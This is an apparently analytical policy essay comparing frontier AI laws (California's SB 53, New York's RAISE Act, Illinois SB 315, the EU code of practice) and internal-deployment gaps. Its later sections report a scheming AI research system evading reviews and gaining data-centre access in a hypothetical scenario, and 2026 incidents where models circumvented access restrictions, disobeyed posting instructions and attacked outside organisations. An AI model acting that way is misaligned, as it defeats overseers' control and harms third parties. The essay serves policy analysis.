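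Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach might be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier. They think frontier developers would still need separate rules, because the most advanced models would pose distinctive risks. For the other developers, they admit, "we do not have any very good answer", though they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

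Their criticism of outdated thresholds is easier to answer. The Center for Data Innovation points out that EU law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, without a fixed figure. It wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition that changes with the capabilities relevant to each risk. Such a definition would stay current, but someone would have to measure those capabilities before anyone knew whether the law applied.

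### Making the system the unit

The same weights can be used in a chatbot or in an agent that runs for a week with access to a command line and a payment account. A rule for systems would require developers to also assess the tools, permissions and inference budget.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI to include systems as well as models, if they are general-purpose and no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes legal limits, comparable to emission standards, on how much agency developers may build into a system. Such a limit could apply to a new scaffold even if the model's weights stay the same. But it would need a measure of agency that a developer can't lower for the test and raise again by changing a permission.

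The main difficulty with regulating systems is how many there are. Each customer can connect different tools, and developers revise scaffolds often, so a rule for systems has to say which changes matter. Rules for models raise a similar problem, deciding when a changed model counts as new, but systems involve far more changes to classify. A spending trigger can also miss important builders of systems. Read literally, Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute counts only spending on developing or training models, so it might exempt a company that spent $1 billion on scaffolds for other companies' models.

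### The same weights in January, April and July

Suppose company A trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. In January it offers the model through its own service and publishes the weights. In April it adds a much better scaffold to the service without changing the weights. In July company B downloads the weights and fine-tunes them with 2 × 10^24 operations, 1% of the original compute, at a cost of about $1.4 million. Company A spends several billion dollars a year on research, and company B spends far less. Both the scaffold and the fine-tuning bring an unexpected gain in hacking ability.

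| What the rule attaches to | January: A releases the model | April: A adds the scaffold | July: B fine-tunes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, with one test before release | A tests the model | Nobody owes anything | Nobody owes anything, unless B's version counts as a new model |
| Model, under EU law | A has notified the Commission; it evaluates the model and reduces systemic risks | A's duties continue, with no new notification | B owes nothing as a provider; A's duties continue |
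| System | A assesses its service; nobody assesses the bare weights | A assesses the changed service | B assesses any system it builds |
| Developer, under a $1 billion trigger | A discloses the release and its precautions | A discloses the scaffold if it expects a substantial gain, or reports the gain later | B owes nothing |

In April, A remains responsible under EU law because its duties continue after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of drafts, explains that further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. A scaffold involves no training, so it is even less likely to create one. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists a model's use among the sources of systemic risk that its provider must assess, so the Commission has grounds to ask A about the scaffold.

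B is not covered in July because it used 2 × 10^24 operations, which is below the Commission's one-third threshold for modifications. That threshold would be 6.7 × 10^25 here. If B had crossed it, B would have had all the duties for models with systemic risk, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Under a rule for systems, B does have a duty but may not be able to carry it out well. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, explain that a company modifying someone else's model may know too little about how it was built to identify the risks, while the original developer can't foresee every modification. They cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards. B might therefore see no reason to look for a problem. And if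 B publishes only its new weights, without a scaffold, it may not have released a system.

Under the developer rule, the result depends on where B fine-tunes the model. If B uses A's fine-tuning service, A stores and runs the new version, so A has to report any major new capability it finds in that version. If B downloads the weights instead, A's reports don't cover B's version.

### Who is expected to produce the surprise

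Testing a model once before release makes sense if any surprises come from the developer's training run. A rule for systems covers cases where customers or other companies build something unexpected from a finished model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule is based on the assumption that the surprises most in need of regulation will come from the leading companies, before or after release.

The evidence on gains after testing slightly favours Ball and Ramakrishnan's assumption. OpenAI's own settings improved GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score far more than METR's outside team could improve GPT-4 with a better scaffold. Strands Agents' figure for Claude Opus 5 is evidence against the assumption, but that figure comes from a vendor.

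Downstream developers, who modify other developers' models, are also far more numerous. Williams and colleagues report that the Hugging Face platform hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases of concrete harm by downstream developers, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. Imposing full provider duties on all of them would be expensive and would mostly burden harmless work.

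Williams and colleagues expect governments will need to regulate the original developer, for example by requiring it to limit which modifications customers can make. If downstream developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level, they would add duties for selected ones, such as testing a modified model for new dangerous capabilities.

If B fine-tuned the model through A's service in July, duties on A would help, because A could refuse the job or test the result. They would help much less if B had downloaded the weights, because A would have needed to take its main precaution in January, when it decided whether to publish them. A company-wide rule therefore still requires a decision about the individual model before an open-weight release.

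### Hybrid triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid, which they call a sensible intermediate step. A law could cover any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations or at a compute cost of at least $100 million, and impose duties on the whole company. California's SB 53 broadly follows this design.

If the rule attached to the developer, one model above the compute threshold would bring the company's other models under the law, including small ones like o1-mini. The law could also cover scaffolds, internal use and security. Disputes about how to count compute would remain, but each company would need to cross the threshold only once. The counting method would hardly matter for a company training far above the threshold.

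The hybrid rule must still specify how to count B's compute. If the law adds A's training compute to B's, B becomes a frontier developer by spending $1.4 million, as would thousands of companies making similar changes. If the law counts only B's own compute, B stays exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a law could cover only developers with both a large model and high spending, which would exempt B under either method of counting.

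*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists other properties that lawmakers could combine to decide when a rule applies: properties of the developer, cost, a model's performance on tests such as finding software vulnerabilities, and its number of commercial users. A rule triggered by the number of users would cover a popular product built on another company's model, but not a dangerous model with few users.

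The duties can also change with the pace of progress, an idea that *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adapts from Basel III, the international rules for banks. Designated laboratories would have the heaviest duties, and their safety buffers would tighten when capabilities rose quickly and relax when progress slowed. A "Capability Surge Index" would track the rate of change across those laboratories, together with results on dangerous-capability tests and benchmarks for agents. Regulators would then not have to assume one rate of progress in advance. But an index based on past change would react late to a sudden jump, such as the one with the first reasoning models.

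A proposal in Lawfare would have a self-regulatory organisation write rules that legally bind all frontier developers, subject to appeal to a government supervisor and then a federal court. Such a body might revise detailed testing rules faster than a legislature, but critics fear that the industry would capture it. It would still need a criterion for who counts as a frontier developer.

B could remain outside all these schemes even if its model became dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan tentatively suggest that a law might also cover any developer whose model or system clearly shows certain highly dangerous capabilities. That would cover B after July, but it would also give B a reason not to look for those capabilities. They identify this problem with triggers based on dangerous properties in general. For this trigger to work, somebody other than B, such as a government institute, would have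 to test fine-tuned models that had become popular or showed signs of unusual ability.

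## The move from release conditions to transparency and incident duties, 2025–2026

California's SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing models that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a frontier AI law built around disclosure instead. These laws broadly follow the hybrid design, in which one very large model subjects its developer to company-wide duties. Covered developers must publish their safety plans, describe their models at release and report serious incidents. Because these duties continue after release, they fit the revised capability-surprise argument fairly well, but this doesn't show that the argument caused them.

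### What the California Report recommended

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked the scholars Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to advise the state. Their group published the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. The report takes no position on any bill.

One passage covers what had changed in the nine months since the veto. It attributes much of the recent progress to models that reason in several steps, such as o1, o3 and DeepSeek's R1, and their improvement to greater use of inference compute. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that taught those models to reason. The passage then cites the companies' own warnings. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic had added safeguards against weapons misuse to Claude Opus 4 because it could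 not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI thought its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

Reasoning models also affected the group's advice on which developers a law should cover. Training compute was already a poor guide to risk. The California Report says it had recently become a worse one because developers were moving compute from training to inference, and because distillation and machine-generated training data had made compute more complex to account for. The report advises against using training compute alone but suggests it as a simple first filter, much as Heim and Koessler had.

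The case for incident reporting is more general, because no safety policy can prevent every harm and a reporting system lets regulators learn about harms that nobody listed in advance. The group recommended mandatory reports from developers, voluntary reports from users and an initially narrow definition of an incident, so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones. It also warned that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines.

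One of its suggestions conflicts with the revised argument. It proposes that developers could be exempted from some mandatory reporting if they test a model sufficiently before release and publish a summary. But incident reports are most useful for finding dangers that such tests could not have revealed, including those that come from later scaffolds or fine-tuning.

### California's SB 53

In May 2025 the California Senate passed SB 53 as a bill to protect whistleblowers, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that the bill's author, Scott Wiener, expanded it into a transparency bill the month after the California Report appeared. It became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto of SB 1047, and took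 effect in January 2026.

The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the model. It would not if only pre-training counted. The definition does not mention compute used to generate training data, which the EU includes, or compute customers use for inference.

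Fine-tuning by another company is harder to classify. The law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used". If that phrase covers only a company's own compute, company B in the earlier example has no duties under the law, because it used little to fine-tune A's model.

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies catastrophic risks, when it considers a capability dangerous, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model evading control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight. The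 developer must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The law does not set the danger thresholds or specify the tests.

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Every frontier developer must include basic information, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They can publish worrying results and release the model the same day if their own frameworks allow it.

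Each large developer also decides what counts as a substantial modification, because its framework has to explain how it makes that judgement. One company could count any change that raises its scores on dangerous tasks, including a better scaffold, while another counts only large training runs. Both would comply with the law, but only the first would have to tell the public about a scaffold that made an old model much better at hacking.

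Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of risks from internal use. Penalties cannot exceed $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer and a much smaller share for the leading ones.

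### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, five days before the final California Report. That version resembled SB 1047 in prohibiting a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, which California's definition does not mention.

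Under the bill, developers were liable only if harm was a "probable consequence" of their own activities, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, overstated this liability when it objected that the bill would make developers liable for what third parties did with their models.

A New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill before signing it, and the legislature then passes them separately as chapter amendments. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* explains that Governor Kathy Hochul's office used this procedure to align RAISE with California's law, and that legislators introduced the amendments on 6 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the two laws as largely identical in scope after the changes. The amendments removed RAISE's prohibition on unsafe deployment and cut the maximum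 penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that large developers must register with a new state office, DIGIT, which will oversee them. A research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks and will independently evaluate advanced AI systems. If the centre retests released models with newer scaffolds and larger inference budgets, it could find capability gains that a developer has missed or chosen not to look for. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* reports that the law does not protect whistleblowers, so the state may hear less from the employees best placed to notice such gains.

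Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that it closely mirrors the other two laws. The Illinois law also requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction does, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* dates the first annual audits to 2028.

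An auditor could discover that a company promised to retest a model every three months but stopped after the first test. If the company never promised to retest, a compliance audit has no commitment to enforce. The usefulness of audits therefore depends on the quality of the frameworks, to which Stelling and colleagues had given low ratings.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union kept a stronger duty before release and set triggers for further assessment afterwards. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it agrees to complete a full risk assessment before putting such a model on the EU market and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. The developer also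 agrees to run lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points that can depend on elapsed time, training compute or inference compute.

The developer must update its report if it has reason to believe its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The code's examples include further post-training, access to additional tools and more inference compute. If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before customers receive the change. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. The code therefore does much more than any of the state laws to turn the revised argument into specific duties.

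Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, impose fines, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that does not sign the code still has to satisfy the Act by other means; Meta decided not to sign in 2025. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

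| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| At release | Published transparency report | Published transparency report | Full risk assessment and a report to the AI Office |
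| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum penalty. But developers in the EU assess their own models and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than obtaining a licence for each model. The Commission can intervene if it disagrees.

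### Why the states dropped the release condition

SB 53 omits SB 1047's prohibition on unsafe release and weakens most of the duties that would have applied afterwards. It requires an annual review of the company's framework, but not the yearly re-evaluation of models or the outside audits in SB 1047, and it allows five times as long to report an incident.

The revised capability-surprise argument does not explain why lawmakers would both add duties after release and remove the condition before it. If models can improve after testing, lawmakers have a reason to add the duties, but not to remove the condition unless they also accept the critics' view that passing a test creates false confidence. Newsom's warning about false security in his veto message concerned smaller models, not tests.

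The record gives more support to political explanations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the states' greater emphasis on transparency, and their reduced emphasis on liability, partly to the controversy over SB 1047. The clearest evidence is a legislative analysis from September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). It lists changes made "to address opposition concerns", including these:

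- removing independent audits, which would have begun in 2030;
- raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million;
- limiting some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm;
- taking away the Attorney General's power to adjust who is covered, and having a state department make annual recommendations to the legislature instead;
- cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

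Several of these changes weakened the parts of the bill best suited to capabilities that change after release. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

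Federal pressure probably affected SB 53 less than what followed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. But The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* says SB 53 became a top target in Washington after Newsom signed it, when its text was already settled. New York negotiated its amendments later, amid concern that national companies would face conflicting state rules. The states also planned for a possible federal law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) says that under all three laws, developers can meet some duties by complying with equivalent federal standards.

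Traces of the post-training argument remain in SB 53. In the bill's opening findings, which explain why it acted, the legislature justifies incident reports as a way to respond if "advanced capabilities emerge in frontier artificial intelligence models", which is close to the 2023 argument. Another finding cites advances in capability reflected in the California Report, whose main examples were reasoning models. None of the findings mentions reasoning models, scaffolds or inference compute. The definition of training compute does name reinforcement learning.

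The new evidence of capability most likely helped persuade legislators that they needed a law, while the veto and industry opposition determined how much the law could require. The EU's code partly supports this reading. Its drafters worked under a statute that already required risk assessments, and they responded to the same technical changes by adding triggers for reassessment while keeping the pre-release assessment.

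California also departed from its advisers on which developers to cover. The California Report had warned against relying on training compute alone and against customary measures of company size, which it said might miss small developers such as DeepSeek. SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. DeepSeek had built R1 on a model pre-trained with far less compute than the law's threshold. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may require another law.

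### What the new duties can catch

Company A, from the earlier example, released a model in January and added a much better scaffold in April. If A has signed the EU code and the new scaffold materially changes what the model can do, A must reassess the risks before customers get it. Under SB 53, A must publish a new transparency report only if the change counts as a substantial modification under its own framework.

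If the scaffold later contributes to a disaster, SB 53 requires an incident report. The law excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, so A could not avoid reporting just by blaming the scaffold. A might withdraw the scaffold after a report. If the state shared the information, other developers about to release something similar might learn of the risk.

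However, SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of or tampering with the weights that results in injury, and loss of control that causes injury. It also covers one case that requires no actual harm, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Suppose criminals use A's new scaffold to steal $200 million from several banks. Because people directed the attack, nobody was hurt and the loss is below $1 billion, A has no duty to report it. The state would not receive early evidence that the model had become more dangerous.

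*Trust but Verify*, Carnegie's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53, notes that models have already found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. SB 53's definition covers an intrusion of that kind only if it causes the required harm or involves the specified kind of deception. *Trust but Verify* therefore concludes that California still has to ensure that developers report enough information about serious incidents, and it calls for a stronger system for evaluating models.

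The Carnegie report nevertheless calls SB 53 a critical first step, because it produces evidence for later policy and uses the companies' own expertise. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report, and Cuéllar worked on both, so this favourable judgement comes partly from people who helped design the approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, also considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

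That reason supports flexible testing methods better than it supports having no release condition at all. A legislature could require a developer to show that a model's risks were acceptable and leave the methods to a regulator. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues more directly against approval before release. It favours disclosure and incident reporting because they leave room for experimentation and let governments build rules around demonstrated risks. This approach works well for harms that start small and that a developer can correct, but badly if the first clear demonstration of a risk is a mass-casualty attack or if the model's weights are already public.

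Disclosure rules also depend on someone checking what companies disclose. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough." The audits in Illinois's law and the evaluation centre in New York's may help, but neither law had taken effect by the end of 2026.

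Even a well-informed government may be unable to act quickly. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to receive and review incident reports but gives it no power to stop a release or recall a model. The public learns less than the government does, because nobody can obtain the incident reports through a public records request, and even the versions sent to legislators may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025). The office's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027, so the law's first year ended without an official public account of how many incidents developers had reported.

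## Capability gains inside companies before any release

The most demanding duties in the state laws and the EU's code apply when a company releases a model, by which time its own staff may have used it for months. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. The report defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. A duty triggered by release comes too late for anything that goes wrong in those months, and it never applies to a model the company keeps for itself.

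### How internal use differs

Employees of an AI company may work with a "helpful-only" version of a model, which complies with any request, while customers usually get a version trained to refuse dangerous ones. Employees may also let a model read the company's code, start training runs or change the software that oversees it. A company with large clusters of chips can give its own researchers far more inference compute than most customers would pay for. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues had little direct evidence about these practices because companies disclosed so little, and they presented much of their account as plausible speculation.

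Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that internal models can change faster than products. A company has to keep a product fairly stable for its customers, but it can regularly fine-tune an internal model on its own code, connect it to other models and split it into variants for different teams. These are all post-training enhancements, so a test of the original model can go out of date within weeks.

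Internal models also help build their successors. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading it. The figure also doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up progress, because handing it a quarter of the work may save little time if the remaining human tasks take as long as before.

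Stix and colleagues illustrate faster research with a hypothetical calculation in which better algorithms normally cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, and an internal AI system raises that factor to 9. Because the square root of 9 is 3, a year of normal progress would then take six months. This doubles the rate of progress on an exponential trend, though they call it a tripling. Tripling the rate would require a factor of 27 a year, which would fit a year of normal progress into four months.

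At the doubled rate, a company that held a model back for six months would make another year's worth of normal progress before releasing it. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a factor of 1.9, is close to that doubling, though it measures benchmark scores.

### Two scenarios from Apollo Research

One of two outcomes that worry Stix and colleagues is that people lose control of an AI system that is doing AI research. They are particularly concerned about scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In their example, a company tells a system to improve AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, so the company gives it more resources and freedom. Reviews and legal checks then slow it down, and it receives an implicit reward each time it quietly gets around one of them and still delivers results. Eventually it has access to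 data centres and to its own successors, and developers who discover the problem may be unable to revoke that access.

In the other scenario, the AI system obeys and the danger comes from the people who control it. An executive and a few trusted researchers might have sole access to a model much better than any available outside the company. They could use it to gain economic or political power or, in the extreme case, to seize control of a government. A coup has traditionally needed many cooperating people, any of whom might refuse, but AI systems could do much of their work. Outsiders might notice nothing, because progress from better software does not require a visible purchase of chips.

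Both scenarios assume that AI greatly speeds up research and that nobody able to intervene notices in time. The loss-of-control scenario also assumes that researchers will not have solved misalignment by then. The weaker claim, that governments may be surprised by a capability the company's staff have watched develop, requires none of these assumptions. Such a surprise had already happened on a small scale in August 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047 without knowing what o1 could do.

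### Whether the law reaches internal use

Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed laws in the United States and the EU to see whether "deploy" could include internal use. Several congressional bills defined a deployer as someone who operates an AI system for internal use or for others. Colorado's AI Act defines "deploy" as using a high-risk AI system, without saying where. A Texas bill defined the word as "put into effect or commercialize", which suggests that a company can deploy a system without selling it. Stix and colleagues concluded that such laws could reasonably cover internal use, but they did not advocate that reading.

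A broad definition of deployment only extends the duties a law already contains. In one example, a laboratory uses AI to divide tasks among its research engineers, and the relevant duty, under a bill in Washington State, is to avoid discrimination. That duty would not address a model's dangerous hacking skills. SB 53 and RAISE, the frontier laws that followed, define deployment more narrowly as making a model available to a third party, so their public transparency reports depend on outside release. Both laws cover internal use in separate provisions.

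Kwon and Casper found three kinds of gaps: unclear scope, reassessment that cannot keep up with changing models, and regulators' lack of independent information. The table applies their analysis to four sets of rules. The federal bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025.

| | Is internal use covered? | When must the company reassess? | What does the regulator learn? |
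|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, but some duties depend on "extensive" use, which the law leaves undefined | The company decides which changes to a model matter, and reviews its framework yearly | Confidential summaries, without the underlying test data |
| RAISE | As in SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus a register of large developers |
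| Federal bill | Developers must take part in evaluations, but the ban on non-compliant deployment applies only outside the company | Mainly before deployment | Code, data and weights on request |
| EU AI Act and code | Disputed | When the company has reason to think its earlier safety justification no longer holds | A general framework and serious incidents; detailed reports only for models placed on the market |

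SB 53 requires a large developer's published framework to address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review its assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. It must also send summaries of internal-use risk to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the office has no independent means of checking them.

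OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code, covers internally used models only "in some cases", and then for risks from circumventing oversight. SB 53 names circumvention as one example of the risks from internal use, so the framework's wording appears narrower than the law's.

Under the federal bill, officials could demand a company's code and model weights, but they would first have to know that the company was training a covered model. If the model is purely internal, only the company knows this. New York's registration requirement partly solves the problem, because the state learns who the large developers are, though not which models they are running.

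In the EU, the dispute arises because the Act treats systems and models separately. It covers a company that puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". But for general-purpose models, the provision on scope refers only to placing them on the market. To cover internal use of models, Kwon and Casper rely on Recital 97, which counts a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A company that gives a model tools and connects it to internal software has arguably done that.

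Kwon and Casper also think the research exemptions are too narrow to rule this out. One applies only to activity before a system goes into service. Another covers systems built solely for scientific research, which they argue excludes speeding up the next commercial model because that is product development.

Recital 97 also contains the best argument against their reading. It excludes a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that its research assistant fits that description, but a regulator could answer that a model writing most of the code for the next product is essential to it. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but cannot create duties alone. Ord had also read the Act as requiring oversight only after a model reaches the EU market.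 Even on the broad reading, the company's own use has to take place in the EU, so a company might avoid the Act by using its newest models only in its American offices.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

An incident inside a company is a capability surprise only if the company did not know its model could do what it did. An incident can also be a failure of behaviour, where the model uses a known ability in a way nobody authorised, or a failure of containment, where it gets through a barrier that should have stopped it.

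OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) disclosed that the company had paused internal access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited use by staff, it got around restrictions on outside access and published a result that OpenAI had told it to post only internally. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company wrote new tests based on the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor.

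The main failures were in behaviour and containment, though the model's capabilities were also somewhat surprising. Earlier models had given up when they met the same kind of restriction, but this one kept trying until it found a weakness. Outsiders also used the method from the published result in a series of record-setting entries to a public contest, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The unreleased model had thus improved other people's AI research before a rule on release could apply to it.

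The July intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was far more serious. It happened while OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of several models. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's findings that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. They were trying to get past a common hacking evaluation. Underhill (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, reports that the models were running with reduced safeguards. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release to the public drove most of the activity, so a duty triggered by that model's release would never have applied.

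CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security, and dates the first signs of the behaviour to May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff then decided the evaluation could continue. The failure therefore involved the agents' behaviour, their containment and the response to a warning. The scale of the agents' cooperation may have surprised OpenAI, but it was testing these models because they might be good at hacking. The testing caused the harm, so a law that requires more testing should also require secure places to do it.

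At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The breaches were mainly a failure of containment. A model that attacks a real target during a hacking exercise may have no unexpected skill.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two slowdowns that OpenAI announced in August. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was holding back its largest planned training run. Its reasons were the Hugging Face intrusion and preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's own framework. Of these events, the Astra finding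 is the most relevant to capability. It shows internal testing working as intended, since OpenAI found the signs before customers had the model. It also shows that a model can become dangerous to its developer, and to others on the internet, well before release.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. The failures were again in behaviour and containment. Anthropic delayed pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks, but said the decision was independent of any incident.

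### Checks, reports and outside evaluators

Most of these failures involved behaviour and containment, so testing only capability before internal use would have prevented few of them. Stix and colleagues recommend that, before staff start using an advanced model, the company also test it for scheming, decide who needs access and put safeguards in place. A dedicated team and an oversight board would supervise its use.

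Their precedents come from other industries. An American chemical company that wants to test-market a new substance must first show the Environmental Protection Agency that it will not present an unreasonable risk. The company must then stay within the quantity and the number of people exposed that it described to the agency.

OpenAI has introduced something similar without being legally required to. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from isolated research to practical use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI conducts the reviews itself, although a committee of its foundation's board oversees the decisions.

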